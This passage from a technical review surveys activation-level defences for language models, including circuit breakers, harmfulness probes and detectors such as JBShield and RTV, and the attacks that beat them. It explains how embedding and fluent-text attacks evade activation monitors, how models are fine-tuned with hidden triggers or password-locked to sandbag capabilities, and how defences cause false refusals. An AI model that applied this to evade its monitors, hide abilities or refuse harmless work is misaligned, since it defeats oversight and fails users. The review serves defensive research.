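Without the cut-off, the loss would keep falling until the new activation pointed exactly opposite to the original. That activation would hold the same information with its sign reversed, and later layers might learn to use it. At 90 degrees, the new activation has no component along the original direction.

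Suppose again that activations had only two numbers, and that the original is $(3, 4)$. The dot product of $(4, -3)$ with the original is $3 \times 4 + 4 \times (-3) = 0$, so the loss is 0. An activation of $(6, 8)$ still has a loss of 1, because it is twice as long as the original but points the same way. The rerouting loss depends only on direction. In practice, activations often became much longer once the circuit breaker took effect, although nothing in the training rewarded this.

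On the retain set, the loss is the plain distance between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \|h - h'\|$$

The retain loss does depend on length. It is 5 when an activation moves from $(3, 4)$ to $(6, 8)$, and about 7.1 when it moves to $(4, -3)$. The model can therefore keep this loss low only by leaving these activations almost unchanged.

The total loss is $c_s \mathcal{L}_s + c_r \mathcal{L}_r$, and the weights change over the $T$ steps of training:

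$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

For Llama-3, $\alpha$ was 10 and $T$ was 150. The rerouting weight starts at about 10 and the retain weight at about 0. Halfway through training they are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Training therefore focuses first on breaking up the harmful activations, then puts increasing weight on keeping everything else intact.

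The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 of the 32. The whole run took about 20 minutes on one processor.

Zou and colleagues also tried other targets for the harmful activations. RMU, an earlier method for making models forget dangerous knowledge, pushes activations towards a fixed random vector. On Llama-3 this training did not converge. On Mistral it gave a lower ASR than rerouting with the cosine loss (2.8% compared with 7.0%), but also a lower score on the conversation test MT-Bench (7.1 compared with 7.5). The cosine loss was therefore a compromise between safety and ability. They suggest that sending the activations towards the refusal direction might produce a clean refusal, but they left this for later work.

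### What happens when the breaker trips

The rerouting loss doesn't specify what the model should write once its activations have changed, so the replies vary. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) shows two replies from a circuit-breaker model to harmful requests made without any attack. One is a polite stock refusal. The other starts a sentence and then breaks down into repeated adverbs and stray symbols, which the researchers attribute to the circuit breaker.

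To see when the circuit breaker takes effect, Zou and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful reply and compared the activations of the original and trained models token by token. From layer 10 onwards, the activations usually diverged while the model was still reading the supplied opening. In one test on Mistral, where they disguised the spelling of the key word, the activations diverged only after the model began to write, so the surface form of the text affected the timing in at least this example.

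Late breaks are risky because the model may already have written part of the answer. The researchers say that attacked models commonly begin on harmful content but switch to nonsense before they reveal harmful knowledge. But *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports finding harmful information before the break in responses from Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls.

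### Results on the models of 2024

Zou and colleagues ran ten tests on each model, one of them without any attack. The table gives the ASRs on HarmBench requests.

| Test | Mistral-7B, original | With rerouting | Llama-3-8B, original | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Readable jailbreaks found by search (AutoDAN) | 93.4% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
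| Rewordings found on another model (TAP-T) | 85.8% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Repeated rewording by an attacking model (PAIR) | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Automated string search (GCG) | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation into six languages | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Supplied opening | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
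| Average | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The advantage of circuit breakers over ordinary refusal training is clearest when the attacker supplies the opening of a harmful answer. On Llama-3, rerouting cut this attack's success rate from 84.9% to 3.3%. This makes sense, because the training examples were harmful answers already under way. Qi and colleagues achieved a similar goal on Llama 2 by training on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer, so this protection does not require acting on the activations.

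Rerouting reduced general ability only slightly. MT-Bench scores fell from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama-3, and the average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most half a point. R2D2, the Mistral model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained against search attacks, scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench, and its average attack success rate was 31.7%.

Rerouting also reduced harmful compliance when models were given images or made to call tools. On LLaVA-NeXT, a model that reads images as well as text, attackers who altered the pixels of an image succeeded 91.0% of the time. A written instruction to refuse unsafe questions did not help (96.2%), but rerouting reduced the rate to 14.3%. Llama-3 complied with 82% of harmful requests before rerouting and 14% afterwards when software forced it to begin its reply with a call to a named tool, such as one that sends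 emails.

The researchers emphasise that the training data did not include the attacks. However, they chose their training settings using attack examples from HarmBench's validation set, so the test conditions were not entirely new to them. They also limited their claims to single requests and did not cover longer conversations. Attackers who later designed their methods around the defence did considerably better than the attacks in these tests.

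### False refusals and unfamiliar harms

The researchers measured false refusals on 500 harmless requests that real users had sent to GPT-4, taken from the WildChat collection. Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, or from 11 requests to 31, and Mistral's rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

WildChat is a mild test of over-refusal because most of its requests probably look nothing like harmful ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used three benchmarks of harmless prompts that models tend to mistake for harmful ones. On these, circuit breakers raised Mistral's average refusal rate from 13.5% to 37.5%, and Llama-3's from 40.3% to 45.2%. How many harmless requests a service wrongly refuses because of circuit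 breakers therefore depends heavily on how many borderline questions it receives.

To explain this, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of 100 harmful and 100 plainly harmless prompts, then applied them to 100 harmless prompts that models often refuse. The classifiers treated these much like the harmful prompts. If harmful and harmless activations overlap in this way, rerouting the harmful ones will move some harmless ones too.

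A circuit breaker can also miss kinds of harm that its training set did not include. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful data into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 on each, and tested every version on all six. Each version worked well on its own category. Its protection against the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the one it was trained on, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Protection carried over to unfamiliar categories better in Mistral. Developers therefore need to anticipate the kinds of harm, even if they don't need to anticipate the attacks.

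### How close these tests come to a change of style

None of the ten tests changes the form of a request and nothing else. Translation and the two kinds of automatic rewording come nearest.

Circuit breakers worked fairly well on translated requests. On Llama-3, the ASR after rerouting was between 2.9% and 5.0% in all six languages, from Mandarin to Guarani. On Mistral, it ranged from 3.7% in Zulu to 12.8% in Thai. But the undefended Mistral had complied with only 6.6% of the Zulu requests, probably because it understood so little Zulu, so the circuit breaker had little to prevent. R2D2, which was trained using only output text, did slightly better than the circuit breaker on translated requests, with an average ASR of 4.7% against 7.3%.

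After rerouting, repeated rewording was the most successful text-only attack on both models. On Mistral it beat even the attacks on the input embeddings and the activations, which require access to the weights. Rerouting also reduced its ASR by the smallest proportion, about two thirds on Mistral and 60% on Llama-3, compared with about 95% on both for the supplied opening. An attacker who rewords a request often changes its apparent purpose too, so these results don't isolate the effect of style. They do suggest that a defence trained on harmful replies can still be sensitive to how someone asks.

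Zou and colleagues base their claim of generality on the idea that the representation behind a harmful output is independent of the attack that produced it. This can't be literally true, because attention lets every token of a reply draw on the request, so the same harmful sentence has different activations after a poem and after a plain question. In practice, generality depends on how different they are. If the content of the sentence mostly determines its activations, they will stay close to those in the training set and the model will reroute them. If the style of the conversation changes them enough, they may fall outside the region that training covered.

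Circuit breakers may therefore work better against some restyled requests than others. If a user asks in verse but the model replies with ordinary prose instructions, the reply resembles the harmful answers in the training set, and a circuit breaker should have a good chance of stopping it. If the user asks for the answer itself in verse or Shakespearean English, the reply's form is probably rare or absent in the training set, so a circuit breaker might be less likely to stop it. Xiao and colleagues found that refusal examples protected a fine-tuned model best when their style matched the attack, and the same might be true of circuit-breaker examples.

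Past-tense requests are another obvious test for circuit breakers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion name representation rerouting and harmfulness probing as possible remedies, because rejecting harmful outputs seems easier to them than patching every input, but they tested neither. The filters OpenAI placed in front of its o1 models, which read only the request, blocked on average 78% of the present-tense requests and 27% of the past-tense versions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that models represent a concept similarly in different languages but differently in different tenses. If so, the good results on translated requests are little evidence that circuit breakers would work on past-tense ones.

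There seems to be no published test of a circuit-breaker model on prompts written in verse or with the tense changed. None of the 36 models in Xiao and colleagues' study of style uses circuit breakers. The nearest later evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared circuit breakers with DPO, which supervises output text. These are their attack success rates on Llama-3-8B.

| Test | No defence | Circuit breakers | DPO |
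|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests | 16.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Automated string search | 13.8% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Repeated rewording | 12.1% | 10.9% | 8.6% |
| Request hidden in program code | 38.5% | 32.3% | 31.5% |
| Encoded request | 14.6% | 15.0% | 7.1% |

Circuit breakers removed 60% to 70% of the successful attacks on the first two tests, about 10% on rewording, and none on encoded requests. The rewording result is much weaker than in the original paper. The training data may explain part of the gap, since Zhang and colleagues describe one of their benchmarks as matching the data behind the defences they compare, which suggests that they retrained the circuit breakers themselves. Encoding and code disguise a request more than they restyle it, but these results are still the opposite of what one would expect if acting on activations made refusal independent of the request's form. DPO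 did at least as well on every test.

DPO paid for this with more false refusals. Its average on the three difficult benchmarks was 55.9%, compared with 45.2% for circuit breakers.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that trying many superficially altered copies of a request in turn could get past the released Llama-3 circuit-breaker model. The basic form of the same attack succeeded only 5% of the time on Cygnet, but the developer has not disclosed all of the model's defences.

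### Reading the activations instead of changing them

Zou and colleagues also tested harmfulness probes, which are classifiers that monitor a model's activations for signs of harm during a reply without altering them. They trained the probes on the same harmful and harmless text as the circuit breakers, using one layer of each model. One probe was linear, and the other was a small network with two hidden layers. If the probe flagged any token, the software stopped the reply and replaced it with a refusal.

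Stopping at a single flagged token makes the threshold delicate. If a probe wrongly flags each harmless token with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance of stopping a harmless reply of $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A probe that raised one false alarm per thousand tokens would stop about a third of harmless 400-token replies. At one per ten thousand, it would stop about 4%. The true figures would be lower because neighbouring tokens have similar activations, which makes errors cluster. The researchers avoided this problem by setting each threshold so that the probe refused about as many WildChat requests as the circuit breaker did.

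| Average ASR over five tests | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small network as probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Representation rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The small network achieved 96% of rerouting's reduction on Mistral and 87% on Llama-3. On Mistral, it did slightly better than rerouting against hand-written jailbreaks and attacks on the input embeddings. In these tests, monitoring the activations therefore provided most of the benefit of circuit breakers without retraining the model.

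The comparison favours rerouting in one respect, because the five tests leave out repeated rewording, which was its weak point. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a probe would have caught that attack. The comparison also favours the probe, because none of the attackers knew about it or tried to avoid it. The researchers say that adversarial attacks can easily defeat probes in general, and they credit the good results here to checking every token of the reply.

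A probe can trigger a clear refusal where a circuit breaker may produce nonsense, and a developer can retrain the probe without changing the model. But a probe is useless against someone who has the weights, because they can run the model without it. The two methods also work well together, since a circuit breaker causes obvious changes in the activations that a probe could detect.

### Later ways of training the activations

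Later methods mostly still move harmful activations and preserve the rest, but they change how far or how selectively they move the harmful ones. Latent adversarial training, such as ReFAT, differs because it still supervises the output text.

*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) replaces the angle with a distance. One part of its loss keeps the model's activations close to those for safe text, and another pushes them as far as possible from the original activations for unsafe text. A cosine loss with a cut-off falls to zero once the activation has turned 90 degrees, but training can keep increasing a distance unless other terms in the loss limit it.

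Zhang and colleagues think that both methods treat harmful examples too uniformly. Some harmful requests have activations close to those of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, and moving them does the most collateral damage. Their own version of rerouting gives these examples less weight. For each harmful example $i$ in a batch, they compute the cosine similarity $s_i$ between its activation and the average for wrongly refused prompts, and set

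$$w_i = \frac{e^{-s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With $\tau = 0.2$ and two examples whose similarities are 0.9 and 0.5, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. The training then moves mainly the example that is easier to tell apart from harmless ones.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the retain set so that each refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer, and the model has more evidence of harm before it declines. They use these examples to preserve activations, whereas Qi and colleagues used almost the same examples to make refusals deeper by supervising the text.

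The table compares the methods on three models. The ASR averages several attacks, and the false refusal rate averages the three difficult benchmarks.

| Method | Mistral-7B: ASR | False refusals | Llama-3-8B: ASR | False refusals | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.1% | 13.5% | 13.7% | 40.3% | 18.1% | 15.1% |
| DPO | 16.9% | 59.7% | 5.2% | 55.9% | 6.3% | 56.8% |
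| Circuit breakers | 9.3% | 37.5% | 7.5% | 45.2% | 16.9% | 15.6% |
| Representation bending | 4.0% | 81.1% | 5.5% | 76.0% | 7.9% | 64.9% |
| Weighted rerouting (Zhang and colleagues) | 12.2% | 21.0% | 8.6% | 25.4% | 17.1% | 14.8% |

On Mistral, circuit breakers beat DPO on both measures. On Llama-3, they were somewhat less safe than DPO but refused fewer harmless prompts. On Qwen, they did almost nothing, and the researchers don't establish why. Acting on the activations was therefore not reliably safer than supervising the text, even against attacks not designed with these defences in mind.

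Representation bending gave the lowest attack success rate on Mistral, but the trained model also refused most of the harmless prompts in the difficult benchmarks. Much of its safety may come from refusing any prompt that looks doubtful.

The weighted version has the best balance on Llama-3, where it refused fewer harmless prompts than the original model. Part of that gain may come from testing on similar data, because the researchers computed the average for wrongly refused prompts from OR-Bench, and one of the three tests is a harder set from OR-Bench. The rate also fell on FalseReject, a separate benchmark, from 44.4% to 24.8%, but it rose slightly on PHTest, the third. The method was still somewhat less safe than ordinary circuit breakers on all three models, though the difference on Qwen was tiny.

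### Detecting and steering at run time

Steering methods alter a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. They can be applied to every request or only when a detector flags possible harm.

*TraceRouter++* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) argues that suppressing individual neurons or features is brittle because harmful content travels through many layers and can take another route. The method first looks for the layer where attention begins to differ between harmful and harmless prompts. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations at that layer into simpler features, and the researchers select those that respond most to harmful prompts. They then trace each feature's influence by switching the features off in turn and recording what changes in later layers.

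While the model runs, the method shifts the selected values towards those typical of safe text. It adjusts each value separately, using a rule from optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For a single number, the simplest case, the rule preserves rank, so a value higher than 90% of those seen on unsafe text becomes the value higher than 90% of those seen on safe text. The method leaves the rest of the activation unchanged at that point, which should do less damage than setting features to zero.

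Shi and colleagues report that their method is more robust than the methods they compared it with, on both language models and models that handle images. They search for the starting layer by measuring attention from explicitly sensitive words to the nouns those words modify. A harmful request made through metaphor may contain no such words, so the selected features might respond less to it.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, apply a linear probe to the prompt once. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the software adds a multiple of the refusal direction (the difference in means) to the model's activations throughout the reply. The probe's own direction detected harm well, but steering activations along it did not control refusal. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal are separate.

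The researchers trained the probe on harmful and harmless prompts placed inside the same jailbreak framings, so it could not use the framing to tell them apart. The same precaution would suit prompts in verse or the past tense, though they did not test either. On prompts matched for wording and structure, the probe separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.99), while a classifier that saw only surface features was near chance at 0.54. The AUC fell to 0.78 in a harder test that left a whole category of prompts out of training, so the probe had trouble with unfamiliar content, as circuit breakers did on Llama-3.

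The tests of the defence covered four kinds of architecture, including state-space models, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text instead of using attention. On Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, attacks that put a fixed text before the request succeeded 98.0% of the time without the defence and 5.0% with it.

Steering itself added no protection, since a rule that returned a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired worked just as well. The defence therefore depends on the detector, which checks only the prompt and would miss a signal that appears during the reply. When attackers optimised their prompts against the defence on Falcon-Mamba, the detector still fired on all 100 prompts and the attack success rate was 1.0%. The same kind of attack weakened the detector on a transformer, the attention-based architecture of Llama and Mistral.

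## Attacks built against representation-level defences

Most tests of circuit breakers and activation probes used attacks that predate these defences. The success of an adaptive attack, one designed to beat a specific defence, depends on the attacker's access to the model, which ranges from setting the vectors that enter its first layer to only typing messages.

### Attacks on the input embeddings

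In Zou and colleagues' tests, attacks on the input embeddings rarely beat circuit breakers. Those results looked suspiciously good, because an embedding attack doesn't have to use real words, and attacks with that much freedom nearly always succeed in other areas of machine learning. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, therefore repeated the test on the two models Zou and colleagues had released, with the same judge but a better search. They then collected 20 replies to each harmful request and counted the request as a success if any reply was harmful.

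| Model | Original test | Better search | Better search, 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with rerouting | 15.7% | 57.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B with rerouting | 9.6% | 51.7% | 100% |

Counting the best of 20 replies raises any success rate, just as checking every token with a probe accumulates false alarms. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 90 independent attempts about 60% of the time, and in 400 attempts about 98% of the time. With 20 attempts, a 14% chance per attempt is enough for a 95% chance overall. Schwinn and Geisler's 20 replies were not independent, because they came from successive stages of one search, but their 100% success rate still doesn't mean that every reply was harmful. The middle column is a better guide to how often one attempt works.

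Judging errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly labelled 1% of harmless replies as harmful, about 18% of requests would have at least one false success over 20 replies. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 replies by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly labelled harmful, but other replies to the same request really were harmful. Among 20 replies it had labelled harmless, they found three harmful ones. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

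They also point out that the same attack succeeded on every request to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and an earlier Mistral-7B, none of which has circuit breakers. So the large advantage of circuit breakers over ordinary refusal training in the original test (an attack success rate of 9.6% compared with 80.4% on Llama-3) depended on a weak attack. The paper doesn't rule out that circuit breakers make each attempt less likely to work, because it gives no single-reply success rates for the other three models.

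Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, investigated why the circuit breaker fails. They found a single set of embeddings that got harmful answers from the Llama-3 circuit-breaker model on 95% of requests they hadn't used in the search. They then trained several harmfulness monitors on that model's activations. Many of the monitors applied to the end of the prompt detected few or none of the attacks, even though the search hadn't rewarded evading a monitor. Monitors applied to the reply still detected the attacks, but gave them much lower scores than ordinary harmful text.

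Bailey and colleagues suggest that rerouting behaves like a built-in harm detector. It scrambles activations in the region it has learned to associate with harm, and the attack succeeds by producing activations outside that region. This fits how rerouting is trained, since the loss changes activations only on the harmful text in the training set.

### Whether embedding access is a fair test

Like Zou and colleagues, Schwinn and Geisler consider embedding access unrealistically strong, at least for attacks on proprietary models, so the 100% figure is little evidence of how vulnerable hosted chat services are. Embedding access is realistic for the two models tested, because anyone can download them. But someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model or edit the weights directly, so a defence that withstood embedding attacks could still be bypassed.

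Zou and colleagues based circuit breakers on the argument that a harmful output has to come from the same internal states whichever prompt elicited it. Embedding attacks produced harmful outputs from states that the training had not covered, which counts against the general argument even if no ordinary user could carry out the attack. Text prompts might still be unable to produce those states, but only attacks made of real words can test that.

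### Evading activation monitors

To get past an activation monitor, an attacker has to produce activations that look harmless and still lead to a harmful answer. If every harmful answer depended on a single direction in the activations, and the monitor detected that direction, removing it would also prevent the harmful answer. If many different activations can lead to the same answer, a monitor may detect only some of them.

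Bailey and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with linear probes, small neural networks and anomaly detectors, which learn what ordinary use looks like and flag anything unusual. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless examples, then measured its recall, the share of harmful examples it flagged.

The better probes usually had a recall of 90% or more against ordinary jailbreaks, although their training data contained no jailbreaks. This is good evidence that a signal of harm survives many attacks that weren't designed to hide it. The monitors that read the reply did best.

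When the researchers searched for embeddings that would also fool the monitor, the monitor's recall often fell from 100% to 0%, while about 90% of the attacks still obtained harmful answers. An attacker may not need to know which monitor is in use. Embeddings that fooled a linear probe also fooled the small networks, and those that fooled a monitor of the reply also fooled monitors of the prompt. Embeddings that evaded an anomaly detector also fooled prompt probes, probably because evading the detector forces the activations close to those of harmless requests. However, embeddings designed to fool a probe didn't fool the anomaly detectors.

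Bailey and colleagues repeatedly retrained the monitor on the attacks that beat it, for over 70 rounds. Each new monitor caught all the earlier attacks, but the attacker always found another that it missed. They acknowledge that many more rounds might eventually exhaust the attacker's options, but they saw no clear sign of progress. If harm lay along only one direction or a handful of them, 70 rounds should have been enough to find them all.

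Attacks using real text lowered every probe's recall, but by less than attacks using embeddings. Here the attacker could see the model's output probabilities and the monitor's score but not the weights. The test covered only 20 requests, and the researchers found no single string that worked across many of them.

Rerouting makes harmful activations look unusual, so combining circuit breakers with a monitor seemed promising. Some anomaly detectors caught more attacks on the circuit-breaker model than on the original Llama-3. But when the researchers designed the embeddings to fool the monitor as well, they could get past every monitor and still get harmful answers in over 75% of cases. They saw similar results on a model with latent adversarial training, which still supervises the output text.

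Hiding harmful activity from a monitor can make the model less competent. In a separate test, the monitor had to detect when the model was writing SQL queries. The model could evade the monitor and still write queries, but more of them were wrong. Such errors might matter a good deal to an attacker who needs long, accurate technical instructions, but may not matter to one who wants abusive text. The harmfulness tests didn't measure this loss of accuracy, because their judge rated only whether answers were harmful.

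Attackers who control a model's training have more options. Bailey and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests whenever a secret trigger appeared, and to keep its activations ordinary. Several kinds of detector missed the trigger, even though the defender trained them on the finished model. An attacker who could only add examples to the training data partly hid the trigger.

### A detector broken and rebuilt

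JBShield's designers reported that attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 0% of the time against their detector, even when the attacker adapted by trying to manipulate the signals it uses. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked it again. They could read the weights and all of the detector's settings, but could change only the text of the prompt.

JBShield computes two scores from the activations at the end of the prompt. The toxic score $s_t$ measures how much the prompt resembles harmful requests, and the jailbreak score $s_j$ how much it resembles known jailbreaks. It flags a prompt only if

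$$s_t \ge T_t \quad \text{and} \quad s_j \ge T_j$$

where $T_t$ and $T_j$ are thresholds. Requiring both scores reduces false alarms, but an attacker then has to lower only one of them.

When Derya and Sunar only weakened the model's refusal, JBShield caught nearly every attack, and at most 6.1% succeeded. When they designed the attack to evade the detector as well, the toxic score fell below its threshold almost every time. JBShield flags a prompt only when both its toxic and jailbreak scores exceed their thresholds, so it missed these attacks even though the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold on every prompt.

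This attack succeeded in 53.4% of the cases where the search produced a candidate prompt in its best main setting, and in 64.1% after one recalibration of the detector. That is about 47 and 59 successes out of all 100 requests. When JBShield adjusted the activations of suspicious prompts instead of blocking them, the rates were 30.7% and 38.0%.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It learns from examples what these numbers usually look like for harmless requests and for plainly harmful ones. It flags a prompt that resembles neither group and leaves the plainly harmful requests to the model's own refusal.

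The comparison uses the Mahalanobis distance. If $f$ is the list of 15 numbers for a prompt, and a group has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the distance is

$$d = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)}$$

Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for which numbers normally rise and fall together. Suppose there were only two numbers, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them was 0.9. A prompt 1 above the mean on both would be about 1.0 away from the mean. A prompt 1 above on one and 1 below on the other would be about 4.5 away, although its ordinary distance is the same. An attack that changes the activations at one layer without matching changes at the others therefore stands out.

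RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had built against JBShield at a threshold meant to flag 5% of legitimate prompts, and 81% of them at a 1% false positive rate. They then attacked RTV itself with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the one against JBShield.

They explain the low rate by a conflict between the attacker's two goals, suppressing refusal and evading the detector. Harmless prompts have a characteristic alignment with the refusal direction, which suppressing refusal disturbs. This is plausible, because the attack suppressed refusal in about 95% of cases but rarely evaded the detector while doing so. Still, the designers of a defence have often failed to find the attack that later breaks it, as happened with JBShield. The 7% rate is therefore a lower bound, measured on one model with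 two versions of the attack.

Derya and Sunar distinguish their setting from that of Bailey and colleagues, whose attacks they describe as needing access to the embeddings. But Bailey and colleagues also partly evaded monitors with ordinary tokens, so RTV would need to be tested against that kind of attack too.

RTV also did worse on fluent text. It caught 58% of jailbreaks that another model had produced by repeatedly rewording the request, while JBShield caught 77%. On another kind of readable jailbreak, RTV caught 72% and JBShield caught 97%. JBShield had an advantage because it learns from 30 examples of each kind of attack, while RTV uses none. Derya and Sunar think that naturally worded jailbreaks produce activations close to those of harmless prompts. Changing a request's style also produces fluent text, so a detector that looks for the internal traces of an artificial string may be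 of little use against it.

### Gradual conversations

Anyone with a chat window can spread a request over several messages. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* examines one method of doing this, Crescendo, which starts with a harmless conversation and moves towards a harmful goal in small steps, building on the model's own replies. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, automated it for ten harmful goals. Each conversation had up to ten turns, and the attacker could go back and try another message up to ten times.

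The attack succeeded in 54.2% of conversations with the Llama-3 circuit-breaker model and in 64.2% of those with the original. In single-message tests, the average success rate against the same circuit-breaker model was 3.8%. The 54.2% and 3.8% figures come from different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, and Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap* that jailbreak success depends on all such choices. It is safer to compare the two models within each study. Circuit breakers reduced the success rate by 90% in the single-message tests (from 38.1% to 3.8%), but by only about 16% in the conversations.

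Even that 16% is uncertain, because with at most 200 conversations per model, a gap of ten points could partly be chance. Some trials also seem to be missing, since the rates for individual goals aren't multiples of 5%, as they would be if all 20 conversations for each goal counted. The benefit varied widely between goals. On one weapons-related goal the success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, and on another it rose from 52.9% to 62.5%.

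To see why the circuit breaker so often failed to act, the researchers carried out five successful conversations by hand and kept the final harmful reply from each. They then fed each reply back to the model, preceded by the last turn of its conversation, then the last two turns, and so on up to the whole conversation. Because the reply's wording stayed the same, any difference in the model's activations for that reply had to come from the context.

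They trained a small classifier to distinguish activations on the circuit-breaker training data from activations on the harmless retain set. On held-out examples, it was 99.9% accurate for the circuit-breaker model. When they applied it to the five replies, the share of tokens it classified as harmful tended to fall as they restored more of the conversation, usually with a sharp drop at the second turn. The share rose again when they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same material. The original Llama-3 showed the same pattern.

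The researchers ran two further tests to find which part of the conversation was responsible. Presenting the whole history as one user message made almost no difference, so the chat-template markers between turns were not the cause. Preventing the model from attending to its own earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations but changed little in others, where the researchers conclude that the user's messages were probably the main influence.

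This analysis contradicts Zou and colleagues' premise more directly than the embedding attacks do. The same harmful sentences had different activations depending on the text before them. After a harmless-looking conversation, their activations resembled those of text that rerouting had trained the model to leave alone. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations, and five examples is a small sample. Either way, the circuit breaker usually failed to stop the conversations.

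It is also more relevant to changes of style. A user who restyles a request can change only the text, and succeeds if the surrounding text moves the model's activations away from those produced by the harmful examples in the training set. Gradual conversations show that ordinary text can do this, but they also break up the request and hide its purpose, so verse or a change of tense may not have the same effect.

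Rewriting a single message can also work when the attacker receives feedback. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tests a detector called ReFuse for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. An automated attacker repeatedly reworded each request and saw the detector's score each time. Its success rate rose with the number of rounds, reaching 11.11% of requests after nine. The study doesn't include attackers who can use the detector's internal calculations.

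### Raising the cost of an attack

Defenders can reply that a defence is useful if it makes attacks take more computation, even if it can't prevent them. RTV is the best example, since attacks on it took an average of about 515 search steps per request, compared with 40 against JBShield, and usually still failed. But 500 steps is a modest amount of computation for someone with an 8-billion-parameter model and a suitable processor, so the attacks' low success rate matters more than the extra steps.

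The extra effort of searching for an attack also matters less if one search serves many requests. Bailey and colleagues found embeddings that worked on requests outside the search, so an attacker would need to find them only once. RTV's attackers had to start a new search for each request. There is a stronger case that a defence has increased the effort of an attack if it forces attackers to repeat the search each time.

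Circuit breakers seem to make text-only attacks just slightly harder. Automated conversations don't require access to the model's weights, and more than half of those in the multi-turn study succeeded. A low success rate per attempt can still be useful if the service limits attempts or suspends accounts that keep asking for harmful material, since otherwise an attacker can keep trying.

### Narrowing the threat model

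Another reply is that many of the most damaging tests assume an attacker whom the defence was never meant to stop. For hosted services, this is a fair reply to the embedding attacks. It also applies to the attack on JBShield, because the attacker needs the model's weights to search for the attack text, although text found on one model sometimes works on another.

Rerouting can also withstand simple attacks on a model's internals. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests models trained to hide an ability unless the user gives a password. One attack, grafting, tries to recover the ability without the password by making a fixed change to the activations. On an ordinary password-locked model, it recovered 99% of the lost performance. When the researchers protected the lock with rerouting, grafting slightly reduced performance, and even fine-tuning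 recovered no more than 19% of the loss.

The researchers explain that rerouting happens every time the model runs, so later layers undo a fixed change made in an earlier layer. They limit this claim to the interventions they tested and acknowledge that embedding attacks tailored to each input break circuit breakers. Muhamed and colleagues removed the refusal direction repeatedly, measuring it again after each removal, and their attack succeeded on up to 75% of requests to a circuit-breaker model. Rerouting therefore seems to resist a single fixed edit much better than an attack that adapts to the rerouting.

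Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single requests, so the result for gradual, multi-turn conversations doesn't contradict them. But a chat service has to allow conversations, and a defence that works only on the first message leaves much of the service's ordinary use unprotected.

### Using representation-level defences as one layer

Companies usually combine several safeguards, so a probe might be worth having if it catches some of what the others miss. That depends on whether they fail on the same prompts. If two safeguards let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the attacks, and their failures have correlation $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

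$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

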